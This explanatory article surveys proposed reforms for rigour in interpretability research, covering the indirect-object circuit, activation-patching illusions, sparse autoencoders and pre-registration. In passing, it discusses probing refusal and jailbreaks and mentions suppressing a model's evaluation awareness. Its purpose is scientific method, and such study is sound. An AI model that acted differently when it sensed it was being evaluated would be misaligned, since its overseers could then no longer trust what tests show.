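# Proposals for more rigorous interpretability research, 2024 to 2026

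## What are the proposed reforms, and where did they come from?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers can read every weight and activation (an intermediate value that the network computes on the way to its answer), and can change any of them and run the network again, but it is hard to turn all those numbers into an explanation.

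Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal components and what they compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in a series of OpenAI posts that began in 2020. Olah was then working on image classifiers and wanted to distinguish his approach from the dominant one, which highlighted the pixels that seemed to matter for a decision. Most of the work is now on language models.

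Between 2024 and 2026, several position papers and forum posts called for stricter standards in interpretability research. Five proposals recur: researchers should say beforehand what result would refute a claim, register predictions before running the experiment, test findings statistically, compare methods with simpler ones, and share benchmarks.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for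 the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. This one has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to direct attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

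The main tool for finding the circuit was activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Here the other input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. If swapping in a head's activation from that sentence lowers the logit difference, the head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which makes the swap only along a chosen route and so separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They worked backwards from the output, first finding three name movers and then looking for the heads that influenced those.

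To check the result, the team used ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets an activation to zero, but later components may depend on its usual value, and the team found the results noisy. They instead replaced the activation with its average over the three-name sentences, which preserves the information about grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice.

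Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues compared the full model's average logit difference, F(M), with the circuit's, F(C). They found |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

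That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads came even closer to the full model on the same measure, within 0.1. Part of the problem is redundancy. When the team ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. If a model ran two identical circuits side by side and either one was enough for the answer, an explanation that described just one of them would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the mechanism.

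Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Whichever set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the two should still behave alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. They reported that their circuit passed when they picked K at random or removed a whole class of heads, but failed when they searched for the K that gave the largest gap. That gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

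The paper also makes something close to a risky prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence in which Mary had a good day raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% with a control sentence that repeated "John" once more. The team conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

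Two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, come up throughout the debate. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. For example, a probe could be trained on the IOI sentences to identify which name occurred twice from the activations at the last word. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will represent only one. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the old objections to probes also apply to SAEs, above all the lack of causal grounding.

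*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this example. It applies sparse features to GPT-2 small on nominally the same task and reports that the model is about 80% accurate, compared with 99.3% in the earlier paper. The difference is probably due to scoring, since the older figure measures only whether the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, not whether it ranks the right name above every other word.

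### What the five demands would add

Wang and colleagues defined their criteria, built a comparison circuit and published their own failed test. Because their work was this careful, comparing it with the proposed reforms is a fair way to see how much more the reformers want.

A falsification criterion is a result, named in advance, that would count against a claim. It is meant to keep an explanation from surviving whatever the experiments find. The completeness test called for a small gap but didn't specify how small, so a gap of 87% could be recorded as a limit of current understanding. If a threshold had been fixed beforehand, the same gap might have refuted the claim that the circuit was complete.

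Pre-registration means recording hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before seeing the data. It is meant to stop researchers from gradually favouring, perhaps without noticing, whichever analysis gives the tidiest story. An IOI study involves many choices that could be swayed this way, such as which sentences to average over, whether to ablate to zero or to the mean, and how to score the answer.

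Statistical tests help researchers avoid mistaking chance, or a quirk of the method, for a mechanism. Some apply the same analysis to a null model, a system built to lack the claimed mechanism. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit there, the original finding is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new one should beat. Requiring baselines helps show whether an elaborate technique works any better than a simple one. When teams design their own evaluations, they can choose, deliberately or not, ones that favour their methods. Shared benchmarks are meant to address this problem.

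### Older roots

These ideas predate 2024. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that evaluation of interpretability largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps barely depend on what a network has learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input, usually an image, that a method identifies as relevant to a network's decision. The team took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the team randomized, while those from plain gradients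 and GradCAM changed. Results for other methods were mixed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though a signed rank correlation between the original and new maps had dropped to zero almost immediately.

In a second test they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and trained it to above 95% accuracy on that data. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible-looking parts of handwritten digits. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. The two tests remain the clearest precedent for checking an interpretability method against a system with nothing to find. A method that fails them is ignoring the model or the data, but its explanations could still be wrong if it passes.

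In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) drew on the saliency episode and a parallel one about single neurons. They thought that the field relied too heavily on intuition, a problem made worse by attractive pictures, and they showed how to improve a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version claims that neurons selective for some feature are the "foundation" of a network's function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no fixed meaning. The lesser claim that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them reveals little about whether they matter. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version in the paper predicts that accuracy will drop in proportion to each neuron's selectivity, on images that contain the feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies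 on patterns spread across many neurons, and specifies what result would favour the rival when the effects of removing each are compared. Leavitt and Morcos did not claim that this approach was new. They considered it ordinary good practice that their field had neglected.

Leavitt and Morcos also make the only visible link to psychology in this early literature, though it is a modest one. They warn that inspecting visualisations by eye adds "researcher degrees of freedom", a phrase Simmons and colleagues used in 2011 for the many small choices about which data to collect, exclude or combine, each of which gives a hoped-for result another chance to appear. These choices were partly blamed for psychology's replication crisis in the 2010s, when researchers repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the original results. Psychologists responded with pre-registration, among other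 reforms. Whether pre-registration would also suit interpretability research is a separate question.

In 2023, a different complaint circulated on AI safety forums, based on a standard from engineering. On this view, an interpretation is good to the extent that people can do something useful with it. If a neuron responds to pictures of dogs, the idea that it is a "dog neuron" remains a hypothesis until a researcher uses it, say by removing the neuron and changing the network's behaviour in a predicted way. Quantitative results and falsifiable hypotheses aren't enough to meet this standard, because a paper can test a precise hypothesis about a measure that has no bearing on any practical task.

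Saphra and Wiegreffe give a partly sociological explanation for why these warnings had to be repeated. Researchers in natural language processing had argued over the same questions for years. Critics of early probes pointed to missing baselines, and found that without proper experimental design many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Mechanistic interpretability researchers then came to language from computer vision, along with many newcomers from AI safety, and did not engage with the community already there. Popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. This history comes from two scholars with a side in it, but the repetition they describe is easy to see in the sources.

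### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

The general calls for reform came in this order:

- May 2024: *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) judges that neither existing paradigm has been fruitful and makes faithfulness the central test for any successor.
- October 2024: Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses of the word "mechanistic", the strictest of which requires a causal claim.
- February 2025: Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour.
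- June 2025: *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends existing philosophical work as a means of clarifying concepts and scrutinising assumptions.
- September 2025: *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) appears in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.
- December 2025: *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a team at Google DeepMind, proposes that researchers check their progress against objective tasks.

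Other position papers from these years make narrower requests, such as audits of published findings against guidelines that the community refines over time.

*Open Problems* carries particular weight because many of the researchers who signed it built the methods it discusses. The signatories include people from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv universities, the evaluation organisation METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper divides reverse engineering into three steps: take the network apart into components, propose what each component does, and validate the proposal. An account of a component's role therefore remains a hypothesis until it is validated. The paper also holds that the field must solve many open problems, including weaknesses in its methods, before it can deliver much of its scientific and practical benefit. This is a considerable admission from practitioners,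 though it does not commit them to a particular test.

### Several meanings of rigour

Nearly everyone in this debate favours rigour, but they mean different things by it. Some mean a causal test, in which researchers use an explanation to predict which changes inside the network should leave the output the same, then make those changes and check. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared three such tests and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. A call for "a causal test" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

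Méloux and colleagues want explanations to be unique, which passing tests does not guarantee, because two incompatible explanations might both pass every available test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives priority to clear concepts. The DeepMind team proposes that researchers avoid fooling themselves by using proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that give empirical feedback and track a larger goal. One of their worked examples is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. On this approach, a researcher can do valuable work without deeply understanding the network.

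A single piece of research can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Wang and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit to quickly find sentences that the model gets wrong, which an engineer would count in its favour. But the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness, and a smaller version of it scored higher on faithfulness.

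## What would count as evidence against an interpretability claim?

A good faithfulness score could not have revealed that the smaller indirect-object circuit was missing two classes of heads. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, call for tests without this weakness. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a false claim would very probably fail. In interpretability, this means asking how likely a method would be to show that a mechanism was absent if it really were.

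Vilas and colleagues use factual recall as their running example, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One proposal is that the recall happens in MLP layers, the blocks between attention layers that process each word's activations separately. The claim that these layers "store facts" is hard to refute, so Vilas and colleagues derive a narrower prediction. Some vectors in the layer's first weight matrix should respond strongly to the words for the subject, here France, and the matching vectors in the second matrix should push the model towards attributes of that subject. Neither an untrained network nor one that uses a plausible rival mechanism should show the same pattern.

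A good account should also distinguish between failures with different causes. A model may fail to name a capital because the fact never appeared in its training data or because the prompt was badly worded. The internal causes are presumably different, so an account that predicts the same thing in both cases is incomplete.

### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability to evaluate models alongside ordinary benchmarks, but argues that its claims must first meet three standards, each tied to a use. Claims must be falsifiable to help engineers debug, so someone who blames an error on a component should be able to change that component and find out if the diagnosis was wrong. Claims must be reproducible to expose bad reasoning behind answers that look fine. They must be predictive to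 warn of failures that nobody has seen yet.

"Reproducible" is broader here than in ordinary use, because the interpretation must also hold on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", one neuron drives the choice of "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, so telling them apart requires a new kind of sentence, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. The neuron should activate on that sentence only if it responds to men. Lee and colleagues admit that both readings could pass as reproducible and that only predictions about new inputs can decide between them, so refuting a claim depends largely on the predictive standard.

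They grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict concepts labelled by experts and base their answers on those concepts. "Attention" refers to explanations that show which words a model attends to. The "no" for sparse autoencoders is based partly on a case in which a "refusal" feature found with chat-formatted data failed to generalise to web text in the same model.

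The table is more useful for provoking discussion than as a measurement, because Lee and colleagues give no rule for awarding the grades and leave out circuits and activation patching, which produce most of the field's causal claims. The "yes" for probing is also hard to reconcile with their own broad definition of reproducibility, since probes can fail on data unlike their training data (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*).

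### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues offer a more exact way to find the weak point of a claim, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

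At the level of association, researchers record which prompts the model refused and train a probe to predict refusal from a layer's activations. They find that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activations, which supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer. This finding does not show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the answer.

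At the level of intervention, researchers overwrite the activations h with a chosen value h̃ and compare the resulting output distribution, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the original, p(y). The "do" marks a value that the researcher has set rather than observed. If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this point affects refusal on the prompts tested. Researchers often go further and claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. To support that claim, they would need to rule out other pathways that could also produce refusals. The experiment also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

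A counterfactual question concerns one case. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, researchers might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim only about that run. To extend the claim to other prompts, researchers need a structural model, which specifies which variables affect which others and what is held fixed.

The counterfactual level fits neural networks a little awkwardly. In medicine, counterfactuals can't be observed because nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation the second time, and see what would have happened. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out what the model would have done had it recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations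 amount to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer.

The levels help determine what would count against a claim. If someone claims that a layer computes refusal, and changing the direction decoded by a probe leaves refusals unchanged, that is at least some evidence against the claim, although the model might also store the same information elsewhere. A second accurate probe would not test the claim. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are assigned to levels, and they attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

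Evidence against an interpretability claim can come from sources other than experiments on activations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* recommended in 2017 that the claim should match the type of evaluation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates claims that mathematics can refute, such as the claim that a model obeys a stated symmetry, from claims about what a type of model cannot do, which a benchmark can refute. Refuting the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs takes a user study.

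### How a patch can change behaviour by an unused route

Evidence from interventions can mislead even when the experiment is careful. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a finer form of activation patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let a_A and a_B be the activations of one component on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

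a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

If the model then answers as though B had some property of A, it is natural to conclude that the component represents that property along v.

The conclusion can be wrong because v may combine two directions, neither of which carries the property in normal use. The first, called disconnected, differs between A and B but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second, called dormant, has the same value on A and B, but changing that value would change the output. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along v does, because the difference between A and B in the disconnected direction changes the value in the dormant one.

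Makelov and colleagues show this with a toy network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first activation is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and only the third carries x to the output. For the input 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching from the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as it would for the input 5, even though the patch did not change the activation that normally carries the input.

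Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The layer 8 MLP sits between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the name movers that act on that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a direction in that layer which, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching the direction they found cut the logit difference by 46.7% on average.

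Two checks showed that the result was misleading. Removing the disconnected part of the direction shrank the cut in the logit difference to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer raised the logit difference by 8%, so the model became slightly more confident in the right name. A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of earlier outputs that later layers read from, passed the same checks. Patching along it cut the logit difference by 140.7%, enough for the model to prefer the wrong name on average. The cut was still 127.5% without the part that the name movers cannot read, and 123.6% with the whole stream patched.

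Testing on new data, the usual safeguard, would not have exposed the misleading direction, because it also worked on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Many such directions are possible, since the layer's activations have 3,072 dimensions and at least 2,304 have no effect on what the layer passes on. The team could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. By the standard of Vilas and colleagues, searching for a direction that shifts the answer is a very mild test, because the search succeeds even in a layer that has learned nothing.

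Calling this an illusion still takes judgement, because the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate. They also concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction the genuine one, but in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

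### Validating a result and identifying a cause

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that episodes like this one show that researchers fail to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experimental result to support a causal claim. Economists are used to stating them. For example, if people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't, the comparison shows an effect of the course only if the two groups were otherwise alike in whatever affects earnings. A larger or more precisely measured gap doesn't establish that the groups were alike.

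Lin and Liu think that interpretability researchers often report validation but leave out identification. Validation, in their terms, is showing that an explanation scores well on a measure such as faithfulness or the size of a patch's effect. Identification is giving the reasons why that score singles out the proposed mechanism as the cause. For example, a patch can have a large effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. Conversely, ablating a neuron may have no effect even though the model has the information, because the information is spread over many neurons.

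Their remedy is a protocol with five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the kind of reasoning that leads from the experiment to the cause.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it directly, show how the conclusions would change if it were violated, or state what finding would count against it.
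5. The authors discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The last option in the fourth requirement is effectively a falsification criterion, although the protocol doesn't require researchers to set it before seeing the data. Lin and Liu want the major machine learning conferences to add the protocol to their submission checklists. They don't ask researchers to adopt any particular theory of causation.

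### The indirect-object circuit under the protocol

Lin and Liu sketch how the protocol would apply to the indirect-object circuit and list three assumptions: that the circuit contains all the pathways the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour the researchers care about. They say that the first two should be tested but do not name results that would refute any of the three, though the published experiments suggest some.

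The assumption that the circuit contains every pathway would fail if the model still reliably preferred the right name after researchers ablated every head in the circuit, or if the circuit did badly on the completeness test. Wang and colleagues' gap of 87% would probably not meet any reasonable threshold, so a paper written to the protocol would have had to claim a partial circuit.

For patches along a single direction, the checks described above can test the assumption about parallel circuits, which fails if the effect mostly disappears once the disconnected part is removed. But Wang and colleagues patched whole heads, so the illusion doesn't bear directly on their circuit. Makelov and colleagues even relied on that circuit to judge which directions were genuine. Lin and Liu blur the distinction between the two kinds of patching when they complain that Wang and colleagues "never engaged"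 with the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. That concern was published a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

Whole heads can also form a dormant pathway, since backup heads take over once researchers ablate the name movers. So the assumption, as Lin and Liu word it, would be doubtful from the start, at least for ablation. They could have made a narrower assumption, for example that no head outside the circuit contributes more after an ablation than before. Measuring an increase in such a head's contribution would refute this narrower assumption.

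It would be evidence against the assumption about the metric if the logit difference moved a lot while the model's answers stayed the same. The misleading direction in layer 8 did something close to this. It cut the difference by almost half but made the model pick the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the score halfway matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. That is a fair reply if the goal is to map contributions, but the 4.2% figure is more relevant to finding out what makes the model name the wrong person. Researchers would need to say which behaviour they mean before anyone could call the assumption refuted.

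### When sparse autoencoders of different sizes disagree

Researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would recover a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption directly by splitting it into claims that could be shown false. If the features are canonical, the set should be unique and complete, and each feature should be atomic, meaning that it doesn't break down into simpler ones.

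One test of completeness compared SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, by moving features from one to another. Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768 features. Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information it had not captured.

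To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a much larger one, which had 49,152 features. An "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into parts for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. A plausible reason is that SAE training penalizes each active feature, so one feature for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate ones for "blue" and "square", even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

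The study covers two fairly small models, and the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions it was meant to break down. The cutoff for a close match was a cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two directions point the same way) of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, and the team chose both values after exploratory analysis. A different cutoff could therefore change the exact percentage of missing features, though the improvement in reconstruction is harder to dismiss.

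Lin and Liu cite these results as showing that about a third of the larger SAE's features are absent from the smaller one, which is too low for the pair with the published count. Their conclusion is also too strong. They argue that without a canonical set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation, so crediting individual features with causal effects is unjustified. But Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features between SAEs of the same size, which one would not expect from arbitrary rotations. A feature can also affect the output without belonging to a unique set. Leask and colleagues give the milder advice to try several SAE sizes and use the one that suits the task.

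### Is it enough to test the assumptions?

In the cases so far, most of the progress came from experiments. Researchers could doubt that SAE features were canonical without a numbered list of assumptions, because the hope that they were was public and an earlier paper had already reported features splitting as dictionaries grew. The study of the patching illusion gives an even stronger reason to doubt that such lists are needed. Lin and Liu call it the most methodologically self-aware paper in their sample of ten and credit it with clearly separating validation from identification. They still mark its disclosure as partial because it describes its assumptions without formally listing them. Readers can easily tell which assumption is being tested, so the lower mark seems to reflect the paper's layout.

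Authors test only the assumptions that occur to them. A list of assumptions shows readers which ones remain untested, and somebody else may know how to test them. *Rigor in AI* (2025), a position paper about AI research in general, distinguishes between failing to recognise a limitation, which leads researchers to make claims they cannot support, and failing to disclose a known one, which leaves others to misread or misuse the result. A good experiment can correct the first failure without correcting the second.

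There is a strong case for declaring assumptions where readers will find them, but a weaker one for giving them their own section, which mainly saves reviewers time. The fourth requirement matters more than the third, because a separate section gives critics nothing to test unless it includes a sentence such as "we would give up this claim if the effect vanished when we patched the whole layer", and that sentence would also help them if it appeared among the results.

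Lin and Liu answer three objections, one of which is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal language, and that anyone else can describe what they found. This boundary may be hard to enforce. Joshi and colleagues had to decide whether a word like "encodes" makes a causal claim, and authors might respond by softening their verbs without changing their experiments.

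Lin and Liu ask researchers only to write down what their interventions already assume, not to adopt the statistical methods of economics. This is their reply to the possible objection that formal disclosure is premature while the field's methods are still changing. The reply seems right for the list of assumptions, since a patching experiment depends on them whether or not researchers state them. It is less convincing for the requirement to name an identification strategy, because interpretability researchers do not yet have a set of recognised strategies with known weaknesses, as economists do.

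The remaining worry is that authors would paste in the same few assumptions and reviewers would approve them without scrutiny. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and propose that guidance for reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for each method, which could help newcomers but would make pasting easier. It is unclear whether reviewers could reliably tell the difference, since two coders in the larger of Lin and Liu's audits agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. A statement of what result would refute the claim is harder to fake, because another team can look for that result.

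## Does pre-registration suit experiments that can be rerun in minutes?

Naming a result that would refute a claim is most meaningful when researchers do it before seeing any results, and pre-registration is meant to show that they did. A clinical trial team enters its main outcome and planned analysis in a public registry before enrolling patients. If the registered outcome is blood pressure after six months but the article reports cholesterol after three, readers can spot the switch. Psychologists can similarly deposit a dated plan with an online registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF).

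The plan records predictions before the results are known, since people easily come to believe that they expected a result all along. It also limits which analyses researchers can choose once they know the results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the data exist and agrees to publish whatever the study finds. Unlike a plan alone, this removes much of the reward for a positive result.

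### Sixty analyses and three lucky ones

Suppose a researcher is looking for an effect that doesn't exist. She can choose among 5 layers, 4 metrics and 3 sets of prompts, which gives 60 possible analyses. If she runs them all at a 5% significance threshold, she will get 3 false positives on average. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Letting her choose between zero and mean ablation would double the number of analyses to 120.

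In practice the analyses are related, because neighbouring layers contain similar activations. The average number of lucky results is still three, but they tend to come in clusters. She may find the effect in two adjacent layers and take the second as confirmation of the first.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the standard of evidence for each analysis, but researchers can only make the correction if they know how many analyses were run. Someone who reads about one analysis can't tell that there were 59 others. A registered plan provides that number. The plan doesn't have to involve significance tests, which many interpretability papers don't use. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can equally well register the quantity they will estimate, the metric and the threshold for a decision.

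### Who has asked for it?

Pre-registration has broad support in interpretability research, but few argue for it in detail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper about statistical testing, lists it only among future opportunities. Vilas and colleagues want concrete predictions for every component of a proposed mechanism, which a pre-registered plan could record. No position paper appears to be devoted to pre-registering interpretability research, and the closest, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, concerns a neighbouring field. The best evidence on whether the practice suits interpretability therefore comes from researchers who have tried it.

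### Four attempts

An early, informal attempt at pre-registration came in 2023 from a team studying a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. Members wrote down their predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. Before publishing their findings, they invited forum readers to make predictions too, such as how likely it was that a probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. The team promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

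Anyone could check the predictions that readers posted as public comments, but the exercise recorded people's expectations and did not commit the team to an analysis. Some questions were about what the team would conclude, so the team itself decided which of those predictions were right. A single forecast of 70% also isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen, and can only be scored together with many others.

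McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds instead. The study began with a small transformer trained on strings of nested brackets. An explicit specification of what the model does had to clear four bars:

- **Behaviour:** the specification's output probabilities differ from the model's by less than 10⁻⁴ on average, measured by KL divergence.
- **Weights:** the largest mean squared difference between matching sets of weights is below 10⁻³, after allowing for rearrangements that leave the computation unchanged.
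- **Patching:** the predicted effects of patching components correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
- **Ablation:** the predicted losses from removing components correlate with the measured losses at above 0.99.

The specification missed the behaviour bar, with a divergence of 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, which McCann reported as a near-miss without changing the threshold. It cleared the other three bars, but McCann acknowledges that those passes are not evidence about the mechanism. Although the thresholds stayed fixed, McCann changed what they measured. Instead of compiling the specification from hand-written code as planned, McCann used the trained model itself with its parts labelled, so its weights were bound to match. The planned method for predicting patch effects did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically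 guaranteed to reproduce the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors.

In a harder test, McCann applied the specification to four other training runs of the same model. It cleared the behaviour bar in three of them. The weights missed their bar by a factor of more than 260 in every run, and the correlations for patching and ablation, which here amounted to a single measurement, were between 0.52 and 0.69. These failures led McCann to the paper's main claim, that separately trained models do the same computation in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. Other evidence supports that claim, including tests on nine larger models, but the four bars were not designed to test it.

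McCann attributes the thresholds to an earlier "position piece" but gives no citation, registry entry or timestamp for it. Outsiders can rerun the supplied code, but they can't check when the thresholds were set or how far the study departed from its plan. McCann describes a change in the training penalty as the only deviation, but also reports a new specification, a new prediction method and a sample a tenth of the planned size.

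Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, wrote down decision rules and, for some tests, the wording of each possible verdict. The study examines a common way to grade explanations of SAE features, in which a language model judges whether marked words in sample texts fit the explanation. Chen found that the layout of the samples often revealed the answer. On 500 features from GPT-2 small, a rule of answering yes whenever the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing scores 0.5. The language models, which did read the explanations, scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the grading software's code. If the marks on negative examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880.

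Chen then tested whether this flaw changed which features looked best explained. The rule was to declare harm if scores on the flawed samples correlated more strongly with the layout than with scores on clean samples, by a margin whose confidence interval excluded zero. The correlation was 0.51 with the layout and 0.73 with the clean scores, so the verdict was "ranking harm not shown", even though evidence of harm would have made a more striking paper.

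Chen also planned to test whether a scorer trained on the flawed samples had learned to ignore the explanations. It would count as ignoring them if it kept at least half its score when the explanation was left blank, but it kept only 12%. Chen objects that the scorer had never seen a blank explanation, and that the same architecture trained without any explanations reached 83% of the full score. Training without explanations may well be the better test, but readers know that Chen hadn't committed to it beforehand.

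Chen added the outcomes to the planning file without editing the rules, and the paper lists deviations and unplanned analyses separately. But the file is due to be released only when the paper is published, so readers can't check the order of events until then.

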